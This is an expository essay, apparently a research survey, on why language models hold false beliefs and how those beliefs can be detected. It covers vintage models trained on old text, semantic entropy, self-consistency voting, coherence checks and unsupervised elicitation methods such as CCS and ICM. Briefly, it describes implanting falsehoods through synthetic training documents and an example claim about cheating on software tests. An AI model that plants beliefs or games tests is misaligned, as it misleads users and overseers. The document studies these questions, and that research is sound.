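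Training on a falsehood can also change the knowledge that might have exposed it. *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes a 3-billion-parameter model whose related beliefs shifted to fit an implanted claim, but so did some unrelated beliefs that should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model preserved its unrelated beliefs better but didn't always adjust the related ones. Adjusting related beliefs makes a model more coherent, but here it also removes evidence against the falsehood. If a model that had learned 1991 also came to date the 1990 exam story to 1992, it would have no evidence left against 1991.

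### Models that know only the past

Implanted falsehoods are a small part of what a model has learned. But a vintage model is trained only on text published before a chosen date, so a whole era's mistakes can go uncorrected. Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1900 is a poor substitute because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out, the prompt doesn't reliably remove later knowledge.

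*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest language models trained on old text so far. Talkie has 13 billion parameters, and its 260 billion tokens of training text are mostly English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. *Machina Mirabilis* (Hla, 2026) describes GPT-1900, which has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues followed with TypewriterLM in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. There is also a Classical Chinese model, *Lüshi-1840* (2026).

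Later knowledge is hard to keep out of a model trained on old text. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed laws from his presidency, although its text should have ended before his election. Scans of old books pick up library stamps, editors' notes and web addresses. Modern knowledge can also enter if a modern model writes or grades the examples that developers use to teach the model to hold a conversation. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by building TypewriterLM's example answers from old documents and rejecting any answer with words that weren't in its source, apart from common ones such as "the". Leaks matter in tests of doubt because a model that has seen one page about relativity might seem to have doubted Newton by itself.

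Vintage models respond differently to events later than their training text. Levine and colleagues measured how improbable short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were under talkie, and found that improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in several vintage models, but not in the modern Llama 3.1 8B. The rise shows that later events are unfamiliar to a model, but not that the model has become less sure of anything in its training text.

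A model trained only on old texts may explain an unfamiliar thing using old ideas. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TimeCapsule*, trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on Victorian texts from 1800 to 1875, and it described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". The researchers value such answers as a way to study how Victorians thought. However, a model that can fit anything into its existing ideas has little reason to doubt them.

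### A contradiction already in the old books

Physics before 1905 offers a natural test, because its books contained a conflict that involved a false claim which almost everyone accepted. The claim was that velocities add. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h on a train that moves at 100 km/h, she passes the trees at 105 km/h. In general, for a speed u inside a vehicle that moves at speed v,

w = u + v

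James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, from the 1860s, imply that light travels through empty space at about 300,000 km/s, and don't mention how the observer is moving. Imagine somebody who chases a beam of light at 100,000 km/s. If velocities add, she should see the light pull away at only 200,000 km/s. If Maxwell's equations hold for her as well, she should see 300,000. Three claims therefore can't all be true:

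- Maxwell's equations are correct.
- Velocities add.
- The same laws of physics hold for everyone who moves at a steady velocity.

As in the story about wearing the watch to an exam before its launch, logic alone doesn't settle which of these claims to give up. Most nineteenth-century physicists gave up the third claim for light. They supposed that a substance called the ether filled space and that Maxwell's speed was relative to it. This removed the contradiction but kept the false claim, just as the assistant in the earlier example gave up the exam story and kept the date 1991.

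The ether then ran into trouble of its own. In the 1880s Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's motion through it and found none. Physicists rescued the ether with increasingly artificial additions until 1905, when Einstein kept the other two claims and gave up the simple addition of velocities. In his theory, known as special relativity, the rule is

w = (u + v) / (1 + uv/c²)

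where c is the speed of light. If u equals c, then w equals c too, whatever v is. For the passenger on the train, the new rule differs from the old one by less than one part in a thousand trillion. This is why the error could be so widespread. Every ordinary observation agreed with the old rule, and independent writers would all have made the same mistake without copying anyone.

Hla gave GPT-1900 the observations that had conflicted with classical physics and asked it which classical assumption failed. Before Hla trained it on this task, it favoured classical concepts. Afterwards it could produce answers that sounded like later physics, but Hla doubts that it understands them.

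That doubt seems justified. Luo and colleagues gave several vintage models multiple-choice school science questions. On the harder set, GPT-1900 got 23.9% right, where guessing would get about 25%. Talkie got 35.6%, and Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size, got 51.6%. The models were tested before any training for conversation or physics problems, but a model that starts at the level of guessing on school science is unlikely to have reasoned its way to relativity.

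Even a perfect score would have shown only that GPT-1900 could resolve a contradiction someone else had found. Whoever writes the question has already noticed the conflict, picked out the few relevant observations from millions of pages, and decided that the fault lies in a classical assumption rather than in the measurements. The model only has to choose which assumption to reject. In 1890 nobody was asking physicists which assumption had failed, and an assistant given ten documents about a watch isn't told that one of them may be wrong. If a classical assumption is always to blame, training on such questions can also teach a model to reject whatever sounds classical, including correct physics.

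To test whether a vintage model can notice errors on its own, researchers would have to leave out the hint. They could take a hundred claims that physics books from before 1900 state with equal confidence, half of which later turned out to be false, and ask the model how sure it is of each. If it were less sure of the false ones, its doubt would be informative in the sense defined earlier. They could also have the model derive a claim's consequences first, and check, for example, whether its confidence in the addition of velocities fell after it worked through the case of the light beam. No one appears to have run such a test on a vintage model yet.

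### Whether a language model could make the leap

The best-known proposal for testing vintage models is much more demanding. Levine and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This theory of gravity extends special relativity to observers who accelerate. Talkie is unsuitable for this test because its training text runs to the end of 1930, long after Einstein published the theory. TypewriterLM's 1913 cutoff is suitable, but its training text is in English, and Einstein published his main papers in German.

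Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks a language model would fail. His paper *LLMs can't jump* (2026) uses Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, as in a proof. Induction finds a general rule in many cases. Abduction invents an explanation for a surprising result. Zahavy grants that language models are very good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, and that a modern one could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions. But he thinks they are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that produced those assumptions.

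Zahavy's argument is partly historical. Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and its one known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Experiments had also shown that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on, to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory could accommodate this. If discovery were just compression, Einstein should have had many observations that Newton's theory described badly, but he had almost no evidence from which to induce a new theory. He couldn't deduce the new assumptions either, because deduction has to start from assumptions. Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed his thought experiments, in which he imagined physical situations from the inside, and proposes that AI systems would need a model of the physical world to do the same.

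The historical part is a good objection to the idea that compression alone leads to the truth. It fits Krestnikov's failure to find a compression effect, although small models trained on maths are weak evidence about physics. The conclusion about language models is less convincing. Zahavy argues that induction and deduction can't produce new axioms, but a program can propose axioms by varying old ones, then deduce their consequences and discard the ones that fail. Experiments are needed to find out whether a language model could do this well enough. Zahavy also understates the clues available to a reader in 1911. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity, by then six years old, doesn't let any influence travel faster than light. Anyone who read about these two accepted theories could have noticed that they contradicted each other, and Zahavy himself mentions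 that Einstein wanted to replace action at a distance.

The vintage models built so far are too weak to settle the question. Talkie's training text ends decades before Python existed, but after seeing a few examples of the language, it managed to write some very short programs. Its best result was a decoder for a simple cipher, which it wrote by changing a plus sign to a minus in the encoder. Levine and colleagues read this as a sign that it understood the idea of an inverse, but developing a new theory of gravity would be far harder. In April 2026 they were training a larger model and estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text.

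Discovering relativity is also much harder than doubting Newton. A physicist in 1890 could have noticed that the three claims about light conflicted, and lowered her confidence in the addition of velocities, without knowing what should replace it. A vintage model could likewise fail Hassabis's test completely and still help a reader decide which parts of an old physics book to check.

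## Asking the same question many times

A user who knows nothing about watches can test an assistant's answer by asking the question again. Language models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If an assistant without a search tool is asked when the F-91W came out and gives 1991, then 1985, then 1994, it probably never learned the date. If it gives 1991 every time, many systems treat the answer as reliable. Researchers call agreement among repeated answers self-consistency.

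### Turning scatter into a number

A program sends the same question to a model several times, often ten. It groups the answers by meaning, so that "1991" and "Casio launched it in 1991" count as the same answer. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which it checks with a language model. The sizes of the groups show how much the answers vary in meaning.

Majority voting returns the answer from the largest group. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed it for reasoning problems in 2022, on the idea that many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer while mistakes lead to different wrong ones. Semantic entropy measures the scatter itself:

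H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of the answers in a group and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose seven of ten answers say 1991, two say 1989 and one says 1990. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 nats, and ten different ones have an entropy of about 2.30. A system can warn the user or decline to answer when the entropy is above some limit.

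The method dates from the early 2020s. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia. It then sampled 20 more versions of each passage and checked every sentence of the original against them. Facts that the model had learned tended to recur, while invented details tended to change. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the grouping of answers by meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger test with ten answers per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning.

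The program can group answers incorrectly. In one example, some answers said that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service in 1998 and others said 1 October 1998. The program put these in separate groups and reported doubt where there was none. How much the answers scatter also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens. At the lowest temperature, a model gives practically the same answer every time, regardless of what it has learned.

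Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for confabulations, which are wrong answers that change by chance. For example, a model might name one target for the drug sotorasib on one attempt and a different target on the next. They said the method doesn't help with mistakes that a model has learned from its training text.

### When voting makes things worse

Voting helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any other. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers, the right answer will usually win a vote. If its errors are all the same wrong answer, a vote among three samples is right 35% of the time and a vote among nine is right 27% of the time. Voting can therefore help one model and hurt another that is equally accurate on single answers.

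Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting does harm. Two small models answered each of the 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond about 64 times. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions. It lowered that chance on 65.7% of the questions for Llama-3-8B, whose overall accuracy also rose slightly. The averages rose because voting helped a great deal on a minority of questions. Both models did only a little better than guessing among the four options, so it isn't surprising that their most common answer was often wrong.

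Bahuguna tested whether token probability can identify the right answer when Qwen's samples disagree, by comparing the probability of each sample's chosen option letter with that of its closest rival. Even samples that disagreed with the majority typically favoured their own letter by odds of at least 780 million to one. Right answers had large leads slightly more often than wrong ones across different questions, but there was no detectable difference within a single question. A likely explanation is that the model's written reasoning has already settled the answer before it gives the letter, so the letter's probability mostly reflects where that reasoning led.

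The right answer often isn't among the samples. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, sampled 16 answers from each of three reasoning models on 150 competition maths questions. In 57% of the cases where the majority was wrong, none of the sampled answers was right, so no method of choosing among them could have helped.

Ma and Zhang then drew eight more answers from the same model and overruled the vote if enough of the eight agreed on a different answer. This rarely changed the result when five or six had to agree, and never did when seven or eight had to. Having the model write eight programs to solve the problem, and running them, worked better. When at least six programs had to agree, this method corrected 2.6 answers per hundred and made no correct answers wrong. Running a program adds a calculation that another written answer lacks, but this doesn't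 help with facts that can't be calculated, such as when Casio launched a watch.

### Errors repeated in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's most likely answer. On a set of science questions, semantic entropy separated Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers from its inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88. For self-consistent errors the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance (0.5). Across four models and two sets of questions, the AUROC for self-consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

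The definition makes this result almost inevitable. Self-consistent errors don't vary when the question is repeated, but some right answers do, so if anything the right answers look more doubtful. The frequency of these errors is more informative. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. So as models improve, checking for variation reveals a smaller share of their remaining errors.

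Estimates of that share vary a lot with the model and the task. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave the same answer all ten times for about 12% of its hallucinations on one set of questions. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain, which can help only if the model is at least somewhat uncertain about the false answer.

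The share was much higher for stronger models in Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. They tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They repeated each question and also reworded it, translated it or changed the order of its options. About 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent across these versions, and 78% of those were identical in every version.

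In their counts, the models were inconsistent on 40% of the answers they got wrong and 7.5% of those they got right, so inconsistency multiplied the odds of an error by about 5.3. That makes it a fairly strong warning, and a much better one than GPT-4o's decisions to withhold answers in the experiment described at the start, which multiplied the odds by about 1.2. Consistency is only weak reassurance, because it lowered the odds of an error by about a third.

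On harder questions, how much a model's answers agree can be a weak guide to whether they are right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined sets of 50 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to GPQA Diamond questions. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time (95% confidence interval 40 to 56%), compared with about 52% overall.

That 48% may be unreliable. The answers came from participants in a graduate course, who wrote their own prompts and didn't record the model version. Some of the questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer marked as correct, which inflates the error rate. The model's agreement with itself was also partly on the option letter rather than the content. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of them. In a small repeat with a recorded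 version, GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini did, but was no more accurate.

The main audit included no models trained to reason before they answer. A rougher check of newer models used ten answers to each of 48 questions. At the same level of agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time.

Identical answers may still come with different explanations. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied a medical question-answering system that samples eight answers, each with a written explanation. On one set of exam questions, 100 of the 746 unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Semantic entropy is zero in these cases, so the researchers measured whether the eight explanations supported one another. They also had the system search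 for evidence against its answer and try again. The system abandoned wrong unanimous answers 14 to 26.5% of the time and right ones 3.3 to 5.5% of the time.

These checks would probably not expose the mistake about the watch. A search for evidence against 1991 finds nothing if every page gives that year. False beliefs can also come with consistent explanations. Models that had learned falsehoods implanted through synthetic documents often supported them with details from those documents.

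### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might make their errors less persistent. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually differ in training and size as well. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, which has a setting that turns reasoning on or off without changing the weights.

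The study ran two sizes of Qwen3 in both modes, along with two reasoning models from the Olmo family and two Gemma models without reasoning training. Each answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples. The main measure was the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical:

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong answers to the problem, n_a is the number that give a particular wrong answer a, and the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose six of eight answers about the watch are wrong, with four giving 1991, one 1990 and one 1992. Then C = (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4. Six identical errors would give 1, and six different ones would give 0. Althoubi averaged the index over all problems with at least two wrong answers.

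| Problem set | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (maths) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (maths) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. If reasoning made no difference, the probability of ten rises would be about 1 in 1,000. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the comparisons involve only two sets of weights and only six of the ten differences were statistically clear individually. On MATH-500, the smaller model produced 339 different answers with reasoning and 522 without. On the multiple-choice sets, it used the same options in both modes, but with reasoning its errors were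 more often the same option.

The comparisons may be skewed because the two modes make errors on different problems. The smaller model gave two or more wrong answers to 25 of the MATH-500 problems with reasoning on and to 117 with it off, and those 25 may be unusual. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparisons using only problems on which both modes had made at least two errors. One comparison had too few problems left, and the index rose in the other nine, by a median of 0.12. Perhaps reasoning removes slips that change from one attempt to the next and leaves errors that come from misunderstanding the problem, but the study didn't test this.

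Concentrated errors should make voting less useful. Reasoning also has an effect in the other direction, because it makes errors rarer. How the errors are spread matters mainly when fewer than half of the answers to a problem are right, since otherwise the right answer nearly always wins. On average, 36.9% of problems were in this group with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. The set of problems that error diversity could decide was thus about 2.7 times smaller, and it shrank in all ten comparisons. (The group includes problems with no right answers at all, which voting can't rescue.)

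Althoubi concludes that the two effects roughly cancel in overall accuracy. On MATH-500, voting among eight answers added 1.1 percentage points to the accuracy of the four reasoning models and 3.5 points to that of the four others, counting Qwen3's two modes separately. But the reasoning models were already right about 96% of the time and had less room to improve. The fairer measure is the share of the possible improvement that voting achieves:

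(accuracy with eight answers − accuracy with one) / (1 − accuracy with one)

By this measure, both groups achieved 25% of the possible improvement. An earlier version of the paper had presented the threefold difference in raw gains as a real effect. However, the evidence for an exact match comes from MATH-500. On the other four sets, reasoning models achieved 16% and the others 9%.

The study also tested whether answers should count for more when a model seems more confident in them. It combined seven ways of weighting votes, using signals such as token probability and length, with eight models and five problem sets. None of the 280 combinations beat plain majority voting by a statistically significant margin after correcting for the number of tests. Weighting changed the chosen answer in only 1.5% of cases, and was right in 56.3% of those. Zhang and colleagues reported that an earlier method,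 which weights answers by the model's stated confidence, matched or beat plain voting with fewer samples. Althoubi used only eight samples per problem and didn't try discarding low-confidence answers, so other methods may still help.

A confidence signal can change its meaning when a model's reasoning is switched on. When the study combined six signals to predict which answers were right, a high token probability counted in favour of an answer from the smaller Qwen3 with reasoning off, but against it with reasoning on. A rule fitted in one mode could therefore mislead users in the other.

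Plain agreement remained a good signal on maths. On MATH-500 its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 for both sizes of Qwen3, though slightly lower with reasoning on. Althoubi also suggests that concentrated errors explain why agreement was so unreliable in Bahuguna's tests. This can't be the full explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model. Errors can evidently become concentrated without reasoning too.

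### What scatter measures

Scatter measures how unstable a model's answer is. An answer can be unstable because the model never learned it, because the problem is hard enough that each attempt goes wrong differently, or because the training text contained conflicting answers. In the last case, the model's answers tend to split in the same proportions as the text. If 80% of the passages give 1991 and the rest give 1989, about 80% of the model's answers will be 1991, and the entropy will be about 0.50 nats. If every passage gives 1991, the entropy will be close to 0. On a well-documented subject, semantic entropy therefore partly measures how much conflict there was in the training text.

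Taking more samples measures the instability more precisely. If an assistant has a 3% chance of answering 1989 and otherwise answers 1991, ten answers will all be 1991 about 74% of the time, but a hundred will all be 1991 only about 5% of the time. Heavy sampling can therefore reveal a second date that the assistant rarely gives. It can also help a user who has fifty launch years to check find the ones the assistant only half learned. But if 1991 is the only year the assistant has ever read for the F-91W, all hundred answers will be 1991.

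## Checking whether different answers fit together

An assistant that dates the F-91W to 1991 a hundred times in a row may still contradict itself when asked a related question. If a user asks whether anyone could have owned the watch in 1990, the assistant might say yes, because it has also read the exam story. The user can see that the two answers conflict without knowing when the watch came out. Logical coherence is the absence of such contradictions among a model's answers to related questions. Testing it doesn't require an answer key, so researchers have tested it on questions whose answers nobody can check.

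### A bet that loses either way

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 to a claim and 0.55 to its negation. If these are treated as prices, someone can sell the model one bet for 0.60 that pays 1 unit if the claim is true, and another for 0.55 that pays 1 unit if it is false. The model pays 1.15 and gets back 1, so it loses 0.15 whether or not the claim is true. This is a simpler version of the Dutch book against three credences of 0.9. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, someone could profit by buying both bets from the model instead.

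Incoherence also makes forecasts less accurate. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If a forecaster gives a claim a probability of 0.60 and its negation 0.55, the squared errors add up to 0.4625 if the claim is true and 0.5625 if it is false. Lowering both probabilities by 0.075 makes them add up to 1 and reduces the total squared error by about 0.011 in either case. The forecaster can therefore be certain of improving this pair of forecasts without knowing whether the claim is true.

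But the guaranteed improvement is tiny. A model that gives 0.99 to the 1991 launch and 0.01 to its negation is coherent, yet its squared errors add up to 1.96 out of a possible 2. A negation check compares a claim only with its denial, so a false belief can pass it as easily as a true one. Questions about a claim's consequences are a stricter test because they connect the claim to things the model learned from other texts, such as the exam story.

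### Checks for models that outperform their judges

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed using such tests on models that are better at a task than any available evaluator. People who can't tell whether a decision is right may still know a rule that right decisions must follow. The team found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record.

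In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested whether forecasts of news events obeyed ten rules of probability. They took some questions from prediction markets and generated others from news articles. A language model then wrote related questions, such as whether two of the events would both happen. The forecasting model answered each question separately.

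To put all ten rules on one scale, the team imagined a trader who bets against the forecasts. Prices move as she trades, and she picks the trades that guarantee her the largest profit whatever happens. For a claim with probability p and its negation with probability q, that profit is

violation = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For forecasts of 0.60 and 0.55, the violation is 0.023. This is less than the 0.15 from the simple bets because the trader's own purchases move the prices against her. The team counted a violation of 0.01 or more as a failed check. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60, which add up to 1.10, produce a violation of about 0.01. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but their violation is 0.057, because near 0 and 1 a small gap in probability is a large gap in odds.

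The table shows six of the ten rules. The failure rates are for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. The correlations are across several forecasting models, and a positive correlation means that models with larger violations also tended to have worse Brier scores. In each pair of figures, the first is for market questions and the second is for news questions.

| Check | Rule | Failed by o1-mini | Correlation with Brier score |
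|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Rewording | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Both events | P(A and B) within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| Condition | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

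The rule about conditions was the best guide to accuracy, and the negation rule was an unreliable one. Over all ten rules, the correlation with the models' Brier scores was 0.62 on market questions and 0.49 on news questions. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same scores. So consistency predicts forecasting skill slightly better than an exam does, though the team tested few models, and stronger models tend to be better at everything. These correlations can help a user choose between forecasters, but they can't identify which of a forecaster's predictions are wrong.

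Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o mini by replacing its forecasts with the coherent ones the trader would move the prices to. Forecasts of 0.60 and 0.55, for example, would become about 0.53 and 0.47. The corrected forecasts followed the rules used to correct them more closely, but they weren't reliably more accurate or better at following other rules. The earlier arithmetic suggests the same result. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the checks for negation, rewording and expected evidence, so consistency is probably more a result of good forecasting than a cause of it.

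### Stable answers that contradict each other

Asking connected questions can reveal problems that repeating the same question does not. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, with its reasoning switched off. They used 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. The labels for the sentence pairs are that the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label, the researchers asked the models whether it applied, whether it didn't, and whether one of the other two did. Finally, they asked which label was right.

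When the researchers repeated a question, Qwen's token probabilities changed by only 0.005 on average. But its probabilities for a statement and its negation, which should add up to 1, were off by 0.293. For Jev, the figures were 0.012 and 0.064. Both models therefore looked much more reliable when the researchers repeated a question than when they negated a statement.

In 196 of 480 pairs, Qwen's token probabilities rejected both the statement and its negation. For the label "the second sentence follows", it gave an average of 0.11 to the label and 0.42 to its negation, which sum to 0.53 instead of 1. When Qwen stated its probabilities in writing instead, the sum missed 1 by an average of only 0.122, and it more often accepted both. So some of the incoherence comes from how the probabilities are obtained from the model. Some may also come from the wording, since Jev's answers differed by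 0.060 on average between "not this label" and "one of the other two labels", which mean the same thing here.

Jev mostly contradicted itself on questions where it was already unsure. Its violations were 0.142 when its probability for a label was within 0.2 of one half, and 0.018 when it was at least 0.4 away. A negation check would therefore seldom catch Jev's confident mistakes. Qwen's violations were about as large when it was confident as when it wasn't, so they give little indication of its uncertainty.

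The most probable label matched the reference answer on 63.8% of items for Jev and 56.3% for Qwen. The more coherent model was therefore also more accurate, but two models are too few to establish a pattern. Li and colleagues also describe a system that would pass every check by giving each label a probability of one third and each negation two thirds, regardless of the item. Simple checks may soon find few inconsistencies in stronger models. The paper mentions a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 followed the negation rule almost perfectly.

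### Comparing the reasons for and against

A model's explanations can conflict too. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) have a model write several explanations that assume a claim is true and several that assume it is false. For each pairing across the two sets, a second model estimates the probability that one explanation contradicts the other. The consistency score is 1 minus the average of these probabilities.

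The method rewards agreement between a model's answers under opposite assumptions because a model with firm knowledge should stick to it. Given the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, such a model explains that the capital is Canberra, whether it was told to assume the claim is true or false. A model without that knowledge is more likely to go along with whatever it has been told to assume.

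The system combines this score with the gap between the model's probabilities for "true" and "false". If both are high, it answers immediately. Otherwise, it searches for evidence. The combined score had a calibration error of 12.9 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims, compared with 23.5 for the model's stated confidence. On a set of claims that require several facts, the whole system with GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.76 for false claims, compared with 0.68 for the best of four rival fact-checkers. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a checker misses false claims or rejects true ones.) But with two of the other models, the system did slightly worse than its closest rival on one set of false claims.

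This system would treat a firmly held mistake as knowledge. If an assistant has only ever read that the watch came out in 1991, it will probably give that year in its explanations under both assumptions. Because the explanations agree and the assistant's certainty is high, the system answers without searching, even if a search would have found the correct year, 1989.

### Using coherence to choose answers

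Some researchers have gone further and used coherence to pick out the true answers. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the best-known early method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in 2022. CCS trains a probe without any known answers. It makes two versions of each question, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. It then trains the probe to give the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋ that minimise

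loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Giving 0.5 to both would satisfy it, so the second term penalises that answer with a loss of 0.25, compared with 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

No term in this formula measures truth. If a probe has zero loss, a probe that reverses all its answers does too, so someone still has to decide which output means "true". More seriously, a probe can satisfy the formula by tracking any clear yes-or-no feature of a question. For example, it could give 1 to the "Yes" version if a character in the prompt agrees with the claim, and 0 if he doesn't. Its loss would be zero, although it would have learned only the character's opinion. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that CCS can fail in this way, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) recount in *Three Concrete Challenges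 and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to solve this problem with internal coherence maximization (ICM). Their method labels a whole collection of claims as true or false and scores the labels together:

score = α × Σ log P(label i | claim i, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

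The sum measures how well the model can predict each label after reading the others, and α sets how much this counts compared with contradictions. The contradictions are simple ones, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct. Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the program searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
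2. It picks another claim, or one it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds likeliest in view of the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and keeps the one with the best score.
4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on, which helps it escape from a bad start.

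Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and a similar pair about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Labeling the claims false, true, false and true is logically consistent, but so is labeling them true, false, true and false. The first set of labels scores higher only because the model already associates harmlessness with honesty.

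The table compares the accuracy of both methods with that of models trained on external labels. All of them used Llama 3.1 base models, which have been trained only to predict text.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Labels from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

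The outside labels for the last task came from single human annotators, and ICM beat them. It was also about 80% accurate at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for people. A model can evidently be more accurate on a subject than the people who mark its work. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

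The result on misconceptions doesn't show that ICM could help a model reject a falsehood that nobody has disputed, which is what the watch example requires. Many people repeat these misconceptions, but a misconception usually becomes famous because writers have corrected it, so the model was probably trained on the corrections too. ICM helped it give the corrected answers.

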